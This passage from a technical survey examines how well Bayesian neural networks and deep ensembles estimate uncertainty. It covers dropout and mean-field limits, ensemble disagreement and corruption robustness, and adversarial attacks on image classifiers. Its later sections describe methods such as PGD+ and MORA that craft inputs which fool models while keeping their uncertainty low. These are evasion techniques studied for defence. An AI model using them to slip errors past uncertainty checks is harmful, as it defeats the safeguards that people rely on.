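Each squared term is convex in $x$, so their sum is too. A mean-field network also has random first-layer weights, which add a term that need not be convex. Its theorem is therefore weaker and needs the conditions on the segment. A network with correlated weights might not have either limit, because negative covariances can cancel the variance at some inputs but not others.

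The exact posterior seems to have the missing uncertainty. Foong and colleagues trained mean-field and dropout networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, one on each side of the origin. They compared the networks' predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula. As a Bayesian neural network gets wider, its predictions approach those of a particular Gaussian process. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Gaussian process predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident between the clusters as at them.

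A second hidden layer removes the theoretical limit. Foong and colleagues showed that, with a large enough network, both methods can then match any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. For mean-field, the construction uses two units in the second layer. One outputs the mean and has a nearly fixed output weight. The other outputs the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean zero and variance one. Training does not find such solutions, though. In the gap, the standard deviations were often about ten times too small compared with the Gaussian process, and adding layers did not help. Variational training lost the right uncertainty even when it started from a solution that had it, so the training objective must be part of the cause.

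This matters when someone uses the uncertainty to make choices. Foong and colleagues used a ship propulsion dataset with 14 input variables. They started with five measurements and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the resulting test error, scaled so that always predicting zero scores about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer: random choice | Four hidden layers: chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers: random choice |
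|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process of the wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The single-layer mean-field network never picked a point from the clusters nearest the center of the data. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had seen approximate methods fail on it, so it illustrates a known failure rather than a typical case. In high dimensions, few points lie between others, and a convex variance function can still rise outside the data, where optimizers often end up. The theorems are therefore a greater concern for gaps within the data than for the region outside it.

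### Dropout and the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the spread of dropout predictions doesn't necessarily do so. Dropout training minimizes an average loss over the dataset. Copying every data point a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so if the dropout rate and regularization stay fixed, the trained weights and the spread also stay the same.

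Their worked example is a linear network with $d$ units that estimates the mean of a random quantity. If $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, the predictions have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ with

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With 100 units and a dropout rate of $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, whether the network was trained on ten observations or ten million. Monte Carlo dropout theory calls for weaker weight decay as the data grow, but weight decay does not appear in this ratio. The ratio depends only on network size and the dropout rate, which practitioners usually choose for other reasons. Later methods fit the dropout rate to the data. Osband and colleagues accepted that fitting the rate improves the approximation, though with no guarantee of how fast.

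A larger network with two hidden layers behaved similarly in their test. The dropout spread did not converge as they added data, while the spread of networks trained on resampled data did. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) adds that dropout gives positive probability to only a finite number of weight settings, four in the paper's small example, whereas a posterior over continuous weights normally covers a continuum. These objections concern the size of the spread more than how it ranks inputs.

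### What an ensemble leaves out

Ensembles avoid the restrictions on dropout and mean-field networks, because nothing forces the weights within a member to vary independently. But their members can still agree far from the data, as Osband and colleagues showed with eleven points spaced evenly from −1 to 1, where the outcome is 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. Networks trained from different random starts fit all the points and hardly disagreed anywhere, even far outside the data. Giving each network its own resample of the data made them disagree more to the right of the data, since some resamples lack the last point. It made no difference to the left, because the points on that side are 0 in every resample and all the networks continued the zeros outward.

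In Bayesian terms, such an ensemble has no explicit prior, so nothing in it represents functions that were plausible before the data arrived. Osband and colleagues add one by giving each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes. The trainable part $f_\theta$ then minimizes

$$\sum_i\left(\tilde y_i-p_k(x_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2,$$

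where $\tilde y_i$ is the outcome with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added, and $\lambda$ is the prior variance of the weights. The member's prediction is $f_\theta+p_k$. Near the data, $f_\theta$ has to compensate for $p_k$, and the members agree. Far from the data it need not, and their different random functions show up as disagreement. For linear models with Gaussian noise, each member trained this way is an exact sample from the posterior.

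That proof doesn't apply to deep networks, where the amount of disagreement far from the data depends on how large the designer makes the random functions. When a learner had to swing up a pole and rewards were rare, it settled for doing nothing if the random functions were small and learned more slowly if they were large. Osband and colleagues wanted uncertainty to draw a learner toward unexplored states. A penalty based on the same disagreement would steer an optimizer away from inputs far from the data, but its size would still depend on the designer's choice.

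A recent successor, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), is also a method for exploration. It puts the prior on the distribution that generates the data instead of on the weights or the function. As the prior's strength goes to zero, the method reduces to the Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly weights the observed data points. Reweighting zeros still gives zeros, so in Osband's example any uncertainty on the left would have to come from the informative part of the prior.

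### Is disagreement a signal of unfamiliar data?

Ensembles usually disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and this is the main reason for using disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement adds anything to what the members report individually. They studied image classifiers, and measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

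$$U=1-\sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. This is zero when one class has all the probability. As with numerical predictions, the ensemble's total is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement, here the variance of their probabilities summed over the classes.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and three trained on ImageNet. They evaluated each ensemble on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as newly collected or artificially corrupted photographs. As expected, ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement was at most a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, or both. The original difference arose because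 the shifted sets contained more images on which individual members were uncertain.

An exact posterior can behave differently from an ensemble. In a one-dimensional example, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the line. At equal noise levels, the posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where there were no data, than between 0 and 5. They concluded that one should not treat ensemble members as true posterior samples, and advised caution about using disagreement among members to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

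The classifier result is limited in scope because a classifier's class probabilities may already spread out on unfamiliar images, so matching on them can remove some of the signal being tested. The same comparison can't be made for networks that predict a number without a variance, since they have no uncertainty of their own to match on. Disagreement was still higher on shifted data overall, so the result is no reason to avoid using it when no other uncertainty estimate is available. But for these classifiers, disagreement did not detect unfamiliarity separately from the classifier's own uncertainty, although the usual decomposition suggests that it would.

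For classifiers too, disagreement measures what averaging gains, as Abe and colleagues showed with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For every image,

$$\text{average Brier score of the members}-\text{Brier score of the ensemble}=\text{disagreement}.$$

A single larger network brings much the same gain as an ensemble. One study compared an ensemble of four medium-sized networks with one wide network of similar accuracy. Their improvements over a single medium-sized network had a correlation of 0.81 across familiar images and 0.76 across shifted ones.

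The same equation implies that rewarding members for differing during training improves the ensemble only if their disagreement grows by more than their average error. In large networks this rarely works. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 1. They can disagree only if one lowers its probability, say to 0.8, which reduces the average to 0.9. Because the correct answer is at the edge of the possible range, the members cannot err on opposite sides of it, so their errors cannot cancel out. Weak networks are often far from the correct answer in different ways, which leaves more room for their errors to cancel.

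Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the effects of encouraging and discouraging diversity among members' predictions in nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging diversity often hurt performance when the networks were large, and discouraging it was often harmless. Mixing architectures and training methods avoids making the members worse, but in a comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles it helped far less than using larger networks, even though larger networks often disagree less. These results concern predictive performance. A designer who wants disagreement only as a warning might accept some loss of accuracy to get more of it, but the study did not test whether the extra disagreement would occur on inputs where the ensemble is wrong.

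### Nearly exact inference on shifted data

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should do best on unfamiliar data if approximation is the whole problem. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with their very compute-intensive run on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, its samples beat an ensemble of 50 networks in accuracy and log-likelihood. They were also slightly better at recognizing images from other datasets, measured by the chance that a random image from another dataset gets lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image. For street-view house numbers, this chance was 0.88, against 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialized detector. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, the samples and the ensemble were practically tied. But on test images corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst of all the methods, and at high intensities even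 a single ordinary network beat it.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explained the result. On strongly pixelated images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for one ordinary network, although the Bayesian average's accuracy had been more than five points higher on clean images.

Their simplest example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are always black and have the value zero. In the first layer, the network multiplies each pixel by a weight. The weight of a border pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the fit to the training data. Call this weight $v$ and all the others $w$. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of the rest, then

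$$p(v,w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,p(v),$$

and the posterior of $v$ is the same as its prior. Every posterior sample therefore contains a random value of $v$. When noise makes the border pixel gray, each sampled network multiplies it by that random value and passes the result on. In a linear model, these random contributions would cancel in the average. ReLU units cut off negative values, so here they don't cancel, and the average prediction itself changes. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the single most probable setting of the weights. It sets $v$ to zero, and the network ignores the border.

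The argument extends to any direction in which the training data do not vary. Suppose all training inputs satisfy a linear equation $\sum_j c_jx^j=c_0$, and the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$. For each hidden unit, with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$, the combination

$$\sum_j c_jw_j-c_0b$$

then keeps its prior distribution, while ordinary training sets it to zero. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, have the same weakness when all small patches of the training images satisfy such an equation.

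The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Along directions in which the digits hardly vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior distribution. Noise in the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the Bayesian network but not the ordinary one, whereas noise in the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally. Very small datasets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 53%, compared with 66% for ordinary training, but with 1,000 digits both reached 90%.

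Ensembles average ordinary networks and keep their robustness, and dropout also stays close to ordinary training. These methods may therefore do well on corrupted images partly because of how they differ from the exact posterior.

Most of these results are about accuracy, and a method could predict badly but still estimate its uncertainty well. In the small CIFAR-10 networks, the Bayesian average had better log-likelihood and calibration than a single ordinary network when results were averaged over the corruptions. Under strong corruption it was much worse than an ensemble on both measures, and for pixelation and one type of noise it was also worse than the single network. Izmailov and colleagues argue that estimated uncertainty should not be near its maximum for an image that is noisy but still easy to recognize.

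That uncertainty may be useful for restraining an optimizer. If all the proteins in a dataset have the same amino acid at one position, the data contain no information about changing it, and a wide spread in predictions there is a reason to avoid the change. An ensemble trained with weight decay may lack that spread. Each member's weights along the unseen direction shrink to zero, so the change doesn't affect their predictions and the members agree. If the change does matter, they all make the same error. Without weight decay, these weights stay at their random starting values, which leaves some disagreement. Osband's fixed networks are designed to add this kind of disagreement.

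Ignoring the border is right for digits, but ignoring the unseen amino acid could be a serious mistake. The training data can't distinguish the two cases, so only the prior can, and more exact computation only reproduces the prior more accurately. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that assumes unseen directions can be ignored. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $I$ the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ a small constant, so weights along unseen directions start close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, though not all. For the protein, it would also remove the uncertainty that signals an unseen amino acid.

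### Surrogates that receive new measurements

Bayesian optimization tests error estimates in actual use. It fits a surrogate to the measurements so far, picks the next input by weighing a high prediction against high uncertainty, measures it, and refits. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared several surrogates on synthetic functions and on practical problems such as placing network coverage and landing a simulated spacecraft. They included

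- standard Gaussian processes, which assume that the function varies in the same way everywhere;
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ensembles of five networks;
- a *linearized Laplace approximation*, which replaces the network by a linear model around its trained weights and puts a Gaussian over those weights;
- infinite-width networks, which are Gaussian processes whose prior over functions comes from a network architecture.

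No surrogate did best on every problem. Among methods that treat all weights of a finite network as uncertain, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best. The Laplace approximation was erratic, and ensembles often stopped improving at noticeably lower values. So better inference helped when the architecture was held fixed. Standard Gaussian processes were competitive on most of the usual benchmarks, while infinite-width networks did best on problems with many inputs, including one with more than 6,000.

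Li and colleagues tested whether the predictions or the uncertainties made the difference by building hybrids that took the mean from one surrogate and the uncertainty from another. On their higher-dimensional problems, the best hybrid combined the mean of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the uncertainty of a standard Gaussian process. The computationally demanding posterior thus had better predictions but less useful error estimates than the much simpler model. The hybrids brought no significant gain in low dimensions. On the problem with more than 6,000 inputs, the infinite-width network had better predictions and uncertainties than the standard Gaussian process, which suggests that the prior over functions can matter more than how one computes the posterior for a finite network.

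The posterior also depends heavily on choices that have little to do with beliefs about the problem. In a toy example with four measurements, adding or widening hidden layers visibly increased the uncertainty, and a small prior variance made it collapse. Searching over architectures greatly improved the results on a pest-control problem but changed little on the coverage problem.

The ensembles had the opposite problem to dropout, in that their uncertainty could shrink when they had fewer data points. Li and colleagues traced this to training. With little data, networks that started from different weights ended up with similar weights and made similar predictions. Changing the number of networks in the ensemble made little difference. Bayesian optimization benchmarks rarely use more than about 600 measurements, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The ensembles did much better when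 the researchers started from 2,000 measurements of a function with 200 inputs.

These rankings may not hold for offline design. In Bayesian optimization, an overrated candidate uses up one measurement, which then corrects the surrogate. Li and colleagues scored each surrogate by the best value it found, so one that was badly overconfident about many of its proposals could still rank highly.

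## Can an input be found on which every ensemble member agrees and is wrong?

In the comparisons above, nobody searched for inputs on which the uncertainty estimate would fail. Researchers who study *adversarial examples* do this by starting from an input that a network handles correctly and looking for a small change that makes it err. With small image classifiers, they have found many inputs on which most networks sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior confidently give the same wrong answer.

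### Why separately trained networks make the same mistakes

*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) formally defines adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. Let $h(f,x)$ be the class that network $f$ predicts for input $x$, and suppose this prediction is correct. An input $x'$ within a fixed small distance of $x$ is an adversarial example if $h(f,x')\neq h(f,x)$. It *transfers* to another network $g$ if the two networks agree on both inputs, so that $h(f,x)=h(g,x)$ and $h(f,x')=h(g,x')$. When an adversarial example transfers to every member of an ensemble, all the members agree on $x'$ and are wrong.

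The simplest attack changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss $L$:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\right).$$

The loss is high when the network gives the true class $y$ a low probability. *Projected gradient descent* raises the loss in many small steps rather than one large one. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

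A linear model shows why such small changes can have large effects, and why an attack on one model can carry over to another that resembles it only modestly. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, as in an MNIST digit, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $784\times0.1\times0.05$, or about 3.9. If the directions are random, the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Now suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first model's on 60% of the pixels. The attack on the first model shifts the second model's output by 0.78, more than five times that standard deviation.

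*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues. In 2015 they attributed transfer to the alignment between adversarial changes and a model's weights. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that this explanation does not hold for networks trained on ImageNet. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists other explanations, including that different networks learn similar things and that the sets of directions in which they are vulnerable overlap. One group estimated that these directions span a 25-dimensional space on MNIST.

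Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, connect transfer to the posterior. A network's final weights depend on its random start and on the order in which it sees the data. Gubri and colleagues argue that this makes a separately trained network roughly a random draw from the posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$. The change $\delta$ most likely to fool an unseen network is then the one that minimizes

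$$\mathbb E_{p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)}\left[p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\right],$$

the average probability of the true class. They approximated this average with sampled networks and attacked ordinary networks that they had not used in the search. On ImageNet the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time when the unseen network had the same architecture.

Such an attack exploits the shared error, so an input found in this way will probably fool a newly trained member too.

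How well attacks transfer depends on what the networks have in common. In experiments on deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred more when the detectors shared a base architecture, and another when they shared pretraining and training data. Members of a deep ensemble usually share all of these, which makes transfer between them more likely but not certain. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen network. An optimizer that queries the whole ensemble can instead check each example against every member's output.

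### Reasons to expect Bayesian networks to resist

If adversarial images lie away from the data, networks sampled from the posterior should disagree about them, and this uncertainty would reveal the attack even when the average prediction is wrong. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested this on MNIST with four approximate Bayesian methods, including dropout and mean-field networks. They attacked the average prediction of 100 sampled networks with a one-step method. Accuracy fell quickly, but all three uncertainty measures rose with the strength of the attack, much as they did under random noise. The same happened with images made to fool a separate, ordinary network. However, one of the four methods was highly confident about some pure noise images. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial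 Example Detection*, reported that the epistemic uncertainty of dropout networks could help detect stronger, multi-step attacks on photographs of cats and dogs.

The same two researchers also gave a theoretical argument in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), which considers a continuous classifier with two classes. The network must classify every training input correctly with certainty, along with every transformed version that keeps the same class, such as a shifted image. By continuity, each of these inputs has a small ball around it in which the predicted probability stays within $\epsilon$ of the right answer. (Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for probabilities, not the size of an attack.) The argument also requires the epistemic uncertainty outside all the balls to exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with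 probability $\epsilon$.

The conclusion follows in two steps. Inside a ball, the prediction is confident and right. Outside, write $p$ for the predicted probability of one class. Since the total uncertainty is at least as large as its epistemic part $I$,

$$H(p)\ge I>H(\epsilon).$$

So $p$ lies between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and the network makes no confident prediction there, right or wrong.

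The argument holds for inputs at any distance from the data, so it would also cover an unrestricted search. However, its condition on the uncertainty comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the sampled networks must disagree wherever the training data and the known transformations do not determine the answer. Gal and Smith point out that they have not proved that such a network exists. They also note that some architectures and priors don't raise the uncertainty fast enough.

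They looked for an approximate case with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic digits. A multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, altered 14% of the labels, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. On an ordinary network, the attack altered 52% and the noise 3%. Doubling the permitted change raised the attack's success to 32% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 97% on the ordinary network. Each step of the attack used one freshly sampled network, which makes it weaker than an attack on the average prediction.

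Dropout fell well short of the ideal. Gal and Smith used a second network that turns points on a plane into digit-like images. They laid a grid over the plane, measured the dropout network's uncertainty at each grid point, and picked points far from the training data where the uncertainty was low. Of the 15 meaningless images they generated, 76% received a class probability above 0.9. The search used no gradients or true labels. An ensemble of dropout networks had fewer of these low-uncertainty "holes" than a single dropout network or an ensemble of ordinary networks.

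### Gradients that cancel

Another theoretical argument concerns the gradient that an attacker follows. Carbone and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the gradients of networks sampled from the posterior cancel on average. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved it under these premises:

- the network is infinitely wide and its weights have independent Gaussian priors, so that it behaves like a Gaussian process;
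- predictions average over the exact posterior;
- all the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space.

The posterior mean of a Gaussian process at an input $x$ has the form $m(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$, where the $x_i$ are the training inputs, the data fix the numbers $a_i$, and $K$ measures similarity. Take the simple case $K(x,x')=g(x\cdot x')$, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the subspace. The slope of the mean along $v$ is

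$$\sum_i a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0,$$

because $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every training input. For wide networks, $K$ also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$. This adds a term proportional to $v\cdot x$, which is zero too if $x$ lies in the subspace. These steps work for any amount of data. Unlimited data enter the argument because they remove the error within the subspace, and with it any slope of the loss there.

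Individual sampled networks can still have steep slopes along $v$, since only the average is flat. The theorem also does not cover inputs that have already left the subspace, or searches that do not follow gradients.

Within these limits, the result would be useful to a designer. If the proteins all share an amino acid at one position and the inputs are centered, the average prediction would have no slope along changes at that position, so gradient ascent would not make them. But Bortolussi and colleagues do not expect the same protection from networks trained on resampled data, as in PETS, because resampling makes the networks vary along the subspace and not across it.

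In their experiments on MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, projected gradient descent failed on 86% of the images for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% for a mean-field network and 33% for an ordinary one. Gubri and colleagues doubted that the reason was gradients cancelling when averaged. They found that between 61% and 87% of the gradients of single sampled networks on MNIST had vanished before any averaging. The gradients of mean-field networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not vanish.

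### Searching for confident mistakes with low uncertainty

An attacker who knows that a system checks uncertainty can search for inputs that both fool the model and pass the check. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated an early detector based on dropout uncertainty, along with most other detectors of the time.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the search as a constrained optimization. For a correctly classified input $x$ and a change $\delta$, they solved

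$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence refers to the wrong class. The uncertainty of a Bayesian network changes too abruptly to optimize easily, so they searched on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty is smoother. The tasks were recognizing spam and telling apart pairs of digits or pairs of clothing items.

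The search produced a misclassification every time, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 0.948. On most tasks, requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence took changes about as large as requiring high confidence alone. Many of the inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks not used in the search. Those networks were mostly confident when right and uncertain when wrong on ordinary data, but this pattern reversed on the transferred inputs, where uncertainty was often low when the answer was wrong. Examples made to fool an ordinary network did not have this effect.

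Low uncertainty here means that the members agree. If five ensemble members give the wrong class an average probability of 0.95, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.25, so no member gives it less than 0.75.

### *Attacking Bayes*

Feng and colleagues re-examined the published claims of robustness for which code was available, and found errors that made the attacks too weak or the comparisons unfair. In Smith and Gal's experiment, one part of the network was in training mode during testing, so the detector could use differences between whole groups of clean and attacked images. A mistake in processing the noisy comparison images also removed most of their content, which made the network overconfident on them. After correction, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

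Several of the studies converted the outputs to probabilities twice, which flattened the probabilities and weakened the attack. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. Rawat and colleagues had already derived the difference. Let $p_i$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to the true class, $L_i=-\log p_i$ its loss, and $\bar p$ the average of the $p_i$. Then

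$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The correct gradient gives more weight to networks that still favor the true class, whereas a plain average weights all networks equally, including those that are already wrong. Some outputs were also so large that rounding turned the gradients into exact zeros, which stalled the attack. That fits Gubri and colleagues' finding that most gradients vanished in single networks.

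Feng and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the attack on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 97% to 2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 94% to 0.1% for mean-field networks. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the theorem explains how real networks behave, but not the theorem itself. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but they tested it with an attack that used a single random network and an unsuitable step size. The penalty's advantage disappeared once Feng and colleagues corrected both.

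Next, Feng and colleagues trained their own networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, mean-field inference and *function-space variational inference*, a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They set three tasks:

- classify attacked images correctly;
- reject attacked images, when half the images are clean and half attacked, by discarding those with the highest total uncertainty;
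- reject images of an unfamiliar kind, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits, after an attack has lowered the uncertainty on them.

For both rejection tasks, the score is the accuracy on the images that are not discarded, averaged over discard rates from 0% to 99%. If the network is right on all clean images and wrong on all others, perfect rejection scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and rejection that discards every clean image first scores 12.5. The table shows results for a small four-layer network.

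| Method | Digits: accuracy before and after attack (%) | Clothing: accuracy before and after attack (%) | Digits: rejecting attacked images | Digits: rejecting unfamiliar images after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | 60 | 47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 27 | 20 |
| Mean-field | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 20 | 18 |
| Function-space | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
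| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and much smaller changes, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5% for the three approximate methods and for an ordinary network. Bayesian networks showed no significant advantage at smaller attack strengths either.

The attack in the first rejection task, called PGD+, takes 40 steps to change the predicted class and then 40 more to lower the uncertainty, while staying within the same distance of the original image. But the 40 steps aimed at the class were often enough on their own, and with only those, the three approximate methods scored between 25 and 39 on digits, far below random rejection. A likely reason is that once a wrong class is ahead, raising the loss further raises the network's confidence in that class. The one-step attack tends to stop where the sampled networks still disagree,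 and rejection worked fairly well against it, with scores between 75 and 89. Rawat and colleagues used only the one-step attack, which may be why their results were so encouraging.

Better inference improved the uncertainty but not the accuracy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 on attacked digits, which is better than chance, but only 41 on attacked clothing. Its network had just 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave under nearly exact inference.

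The third task resembles design in that clothing has no correct label among the digits, so the attacker only has to reduce the uncertainty. Before the attack, all four methods scored about 84. Afterwards, the approximate methods discarded the digits, which they classified correctly, before the clothing.

These were Bayesian networks rather than deep ensembles, but *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian network whose very flexible prior has been fitted to the data. Feng and colleagues also cite an attack by Zeng and colleagues (2022) that stopped deep ensembles from detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks the uncertainty itself. Small changes to images of digits shifted a variational network's entropy so much that the entropy became unreliable for recognizing unfamiliar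 inputs. The paper also applies its attacks to deep ensembles.

Training on attacked inputs is the standard defense for ordinary networks, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) extends it to Bayesian networks, testing them against PGD+ and an attack that maximizes entropy. Feng and colleagues object that earlier Bayesian versions of this defense replace the data with attacked versions, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. A separate approach computes certified bounds for Bayesian networks, which hold against every input change of a given size.

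### Ensembles trained to fail differently

If members fail together because attacks transfer between them, they could be trained so that attacks do not transfer. Of the several defenses that take this approach, one penalizes members whose gradients point in similar directions, and another trains each member on adversarial examples made for the others. The defended ensembles appeared to keep much of their accuracy under attack.

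*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) showed that tests using standard attacks had overestimated the robustness of these defenses. When members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the sum, which gives the attacker little guidance even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The paper's attack adjusts each member's weight at every step according to how easy that member is to attack. It reduced the accuracy of most of the defenses to 0% or nearly 0% on CIFAR-10 while changing each pixel value by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness levels.

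Many of these attacks succeeded while most members were still right, which can happen when an ensemble adds up raw scores. If five members prefer the right class by one point each and three prefer the wrong one by three points each, the wrong class wins nine to five. A penalty on disagreement might catch such an input. The result shows that making members different does not protect the average, but it does not show whether doing so makes unanimous mistakes harder to find.

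Making each member more robust may also have a drawback. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on networks trained to resist attacks transfer to other networks much better than those made on ordinary networks. An ensemble of such networks might make fewer mistakes, but its members could share a larger fraction of them.

### What carries over to planners and designers

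An attacker on an image classifier keeps the change so small that the true class stays the same. Any change in the prediction is then an error. A planner or designer can go anywhere in the input space, which can only increase the largest error within reach, but the true value changes along the way and a high score may be deserved. With $q$ for the true value, $e$ for the error of the mean prediction, $u$ for the reported uncertainty and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty, the attacker maximizes $e(x)$ near a fixed input, while the penalized optimizer maximizes

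$$q(x)+e(x)-\lambda u(x).$$

Grosse and colleagues also searched for a strong prediction with low uncertainty, but they accepted only wrong answers. A planner will therefore not necessarily choose confident mistakes over inputs that are really good, even though such mistakes exist.

A search can find errors without the true label. Gal and Smith's search for holes did not use one, nor did the attack on unfamiliar images, and PGD+ used the network's own prediction instead. A designer's search can also become more like an attack as it succeeds. The slope of $q$ is zero at the best design within a region and small nearby. Any slope left in the predicted score there comes from the error, so further steps mainly increase $e$. The same happens whenever some features of the input affect the surrogate but not the true value.

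The search method also matters. When Feng and colleagues added random noise whose standard deviation matched the attack's limit, rejection by uncertainty still scored between 98 and 100 in the small network, but gradient attacks within the same limit defeated it. Gradient-based design, such as the procedure Kim and colleagues describe, is therefore closer to these attacks than choosing among random candidates is. PETS falls in between because it uses no gradients but concentrates its samples around plans that have already scored well. Its inputs are also short action sequences instead of hundreds of pixels, which leaves fewer directions in which small errors can add up. Searches for adversarial plans in learned dynamics models test more directly how much of this applies to planning.

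## Does ensemble disagreement reveal the errors that planners exploit?

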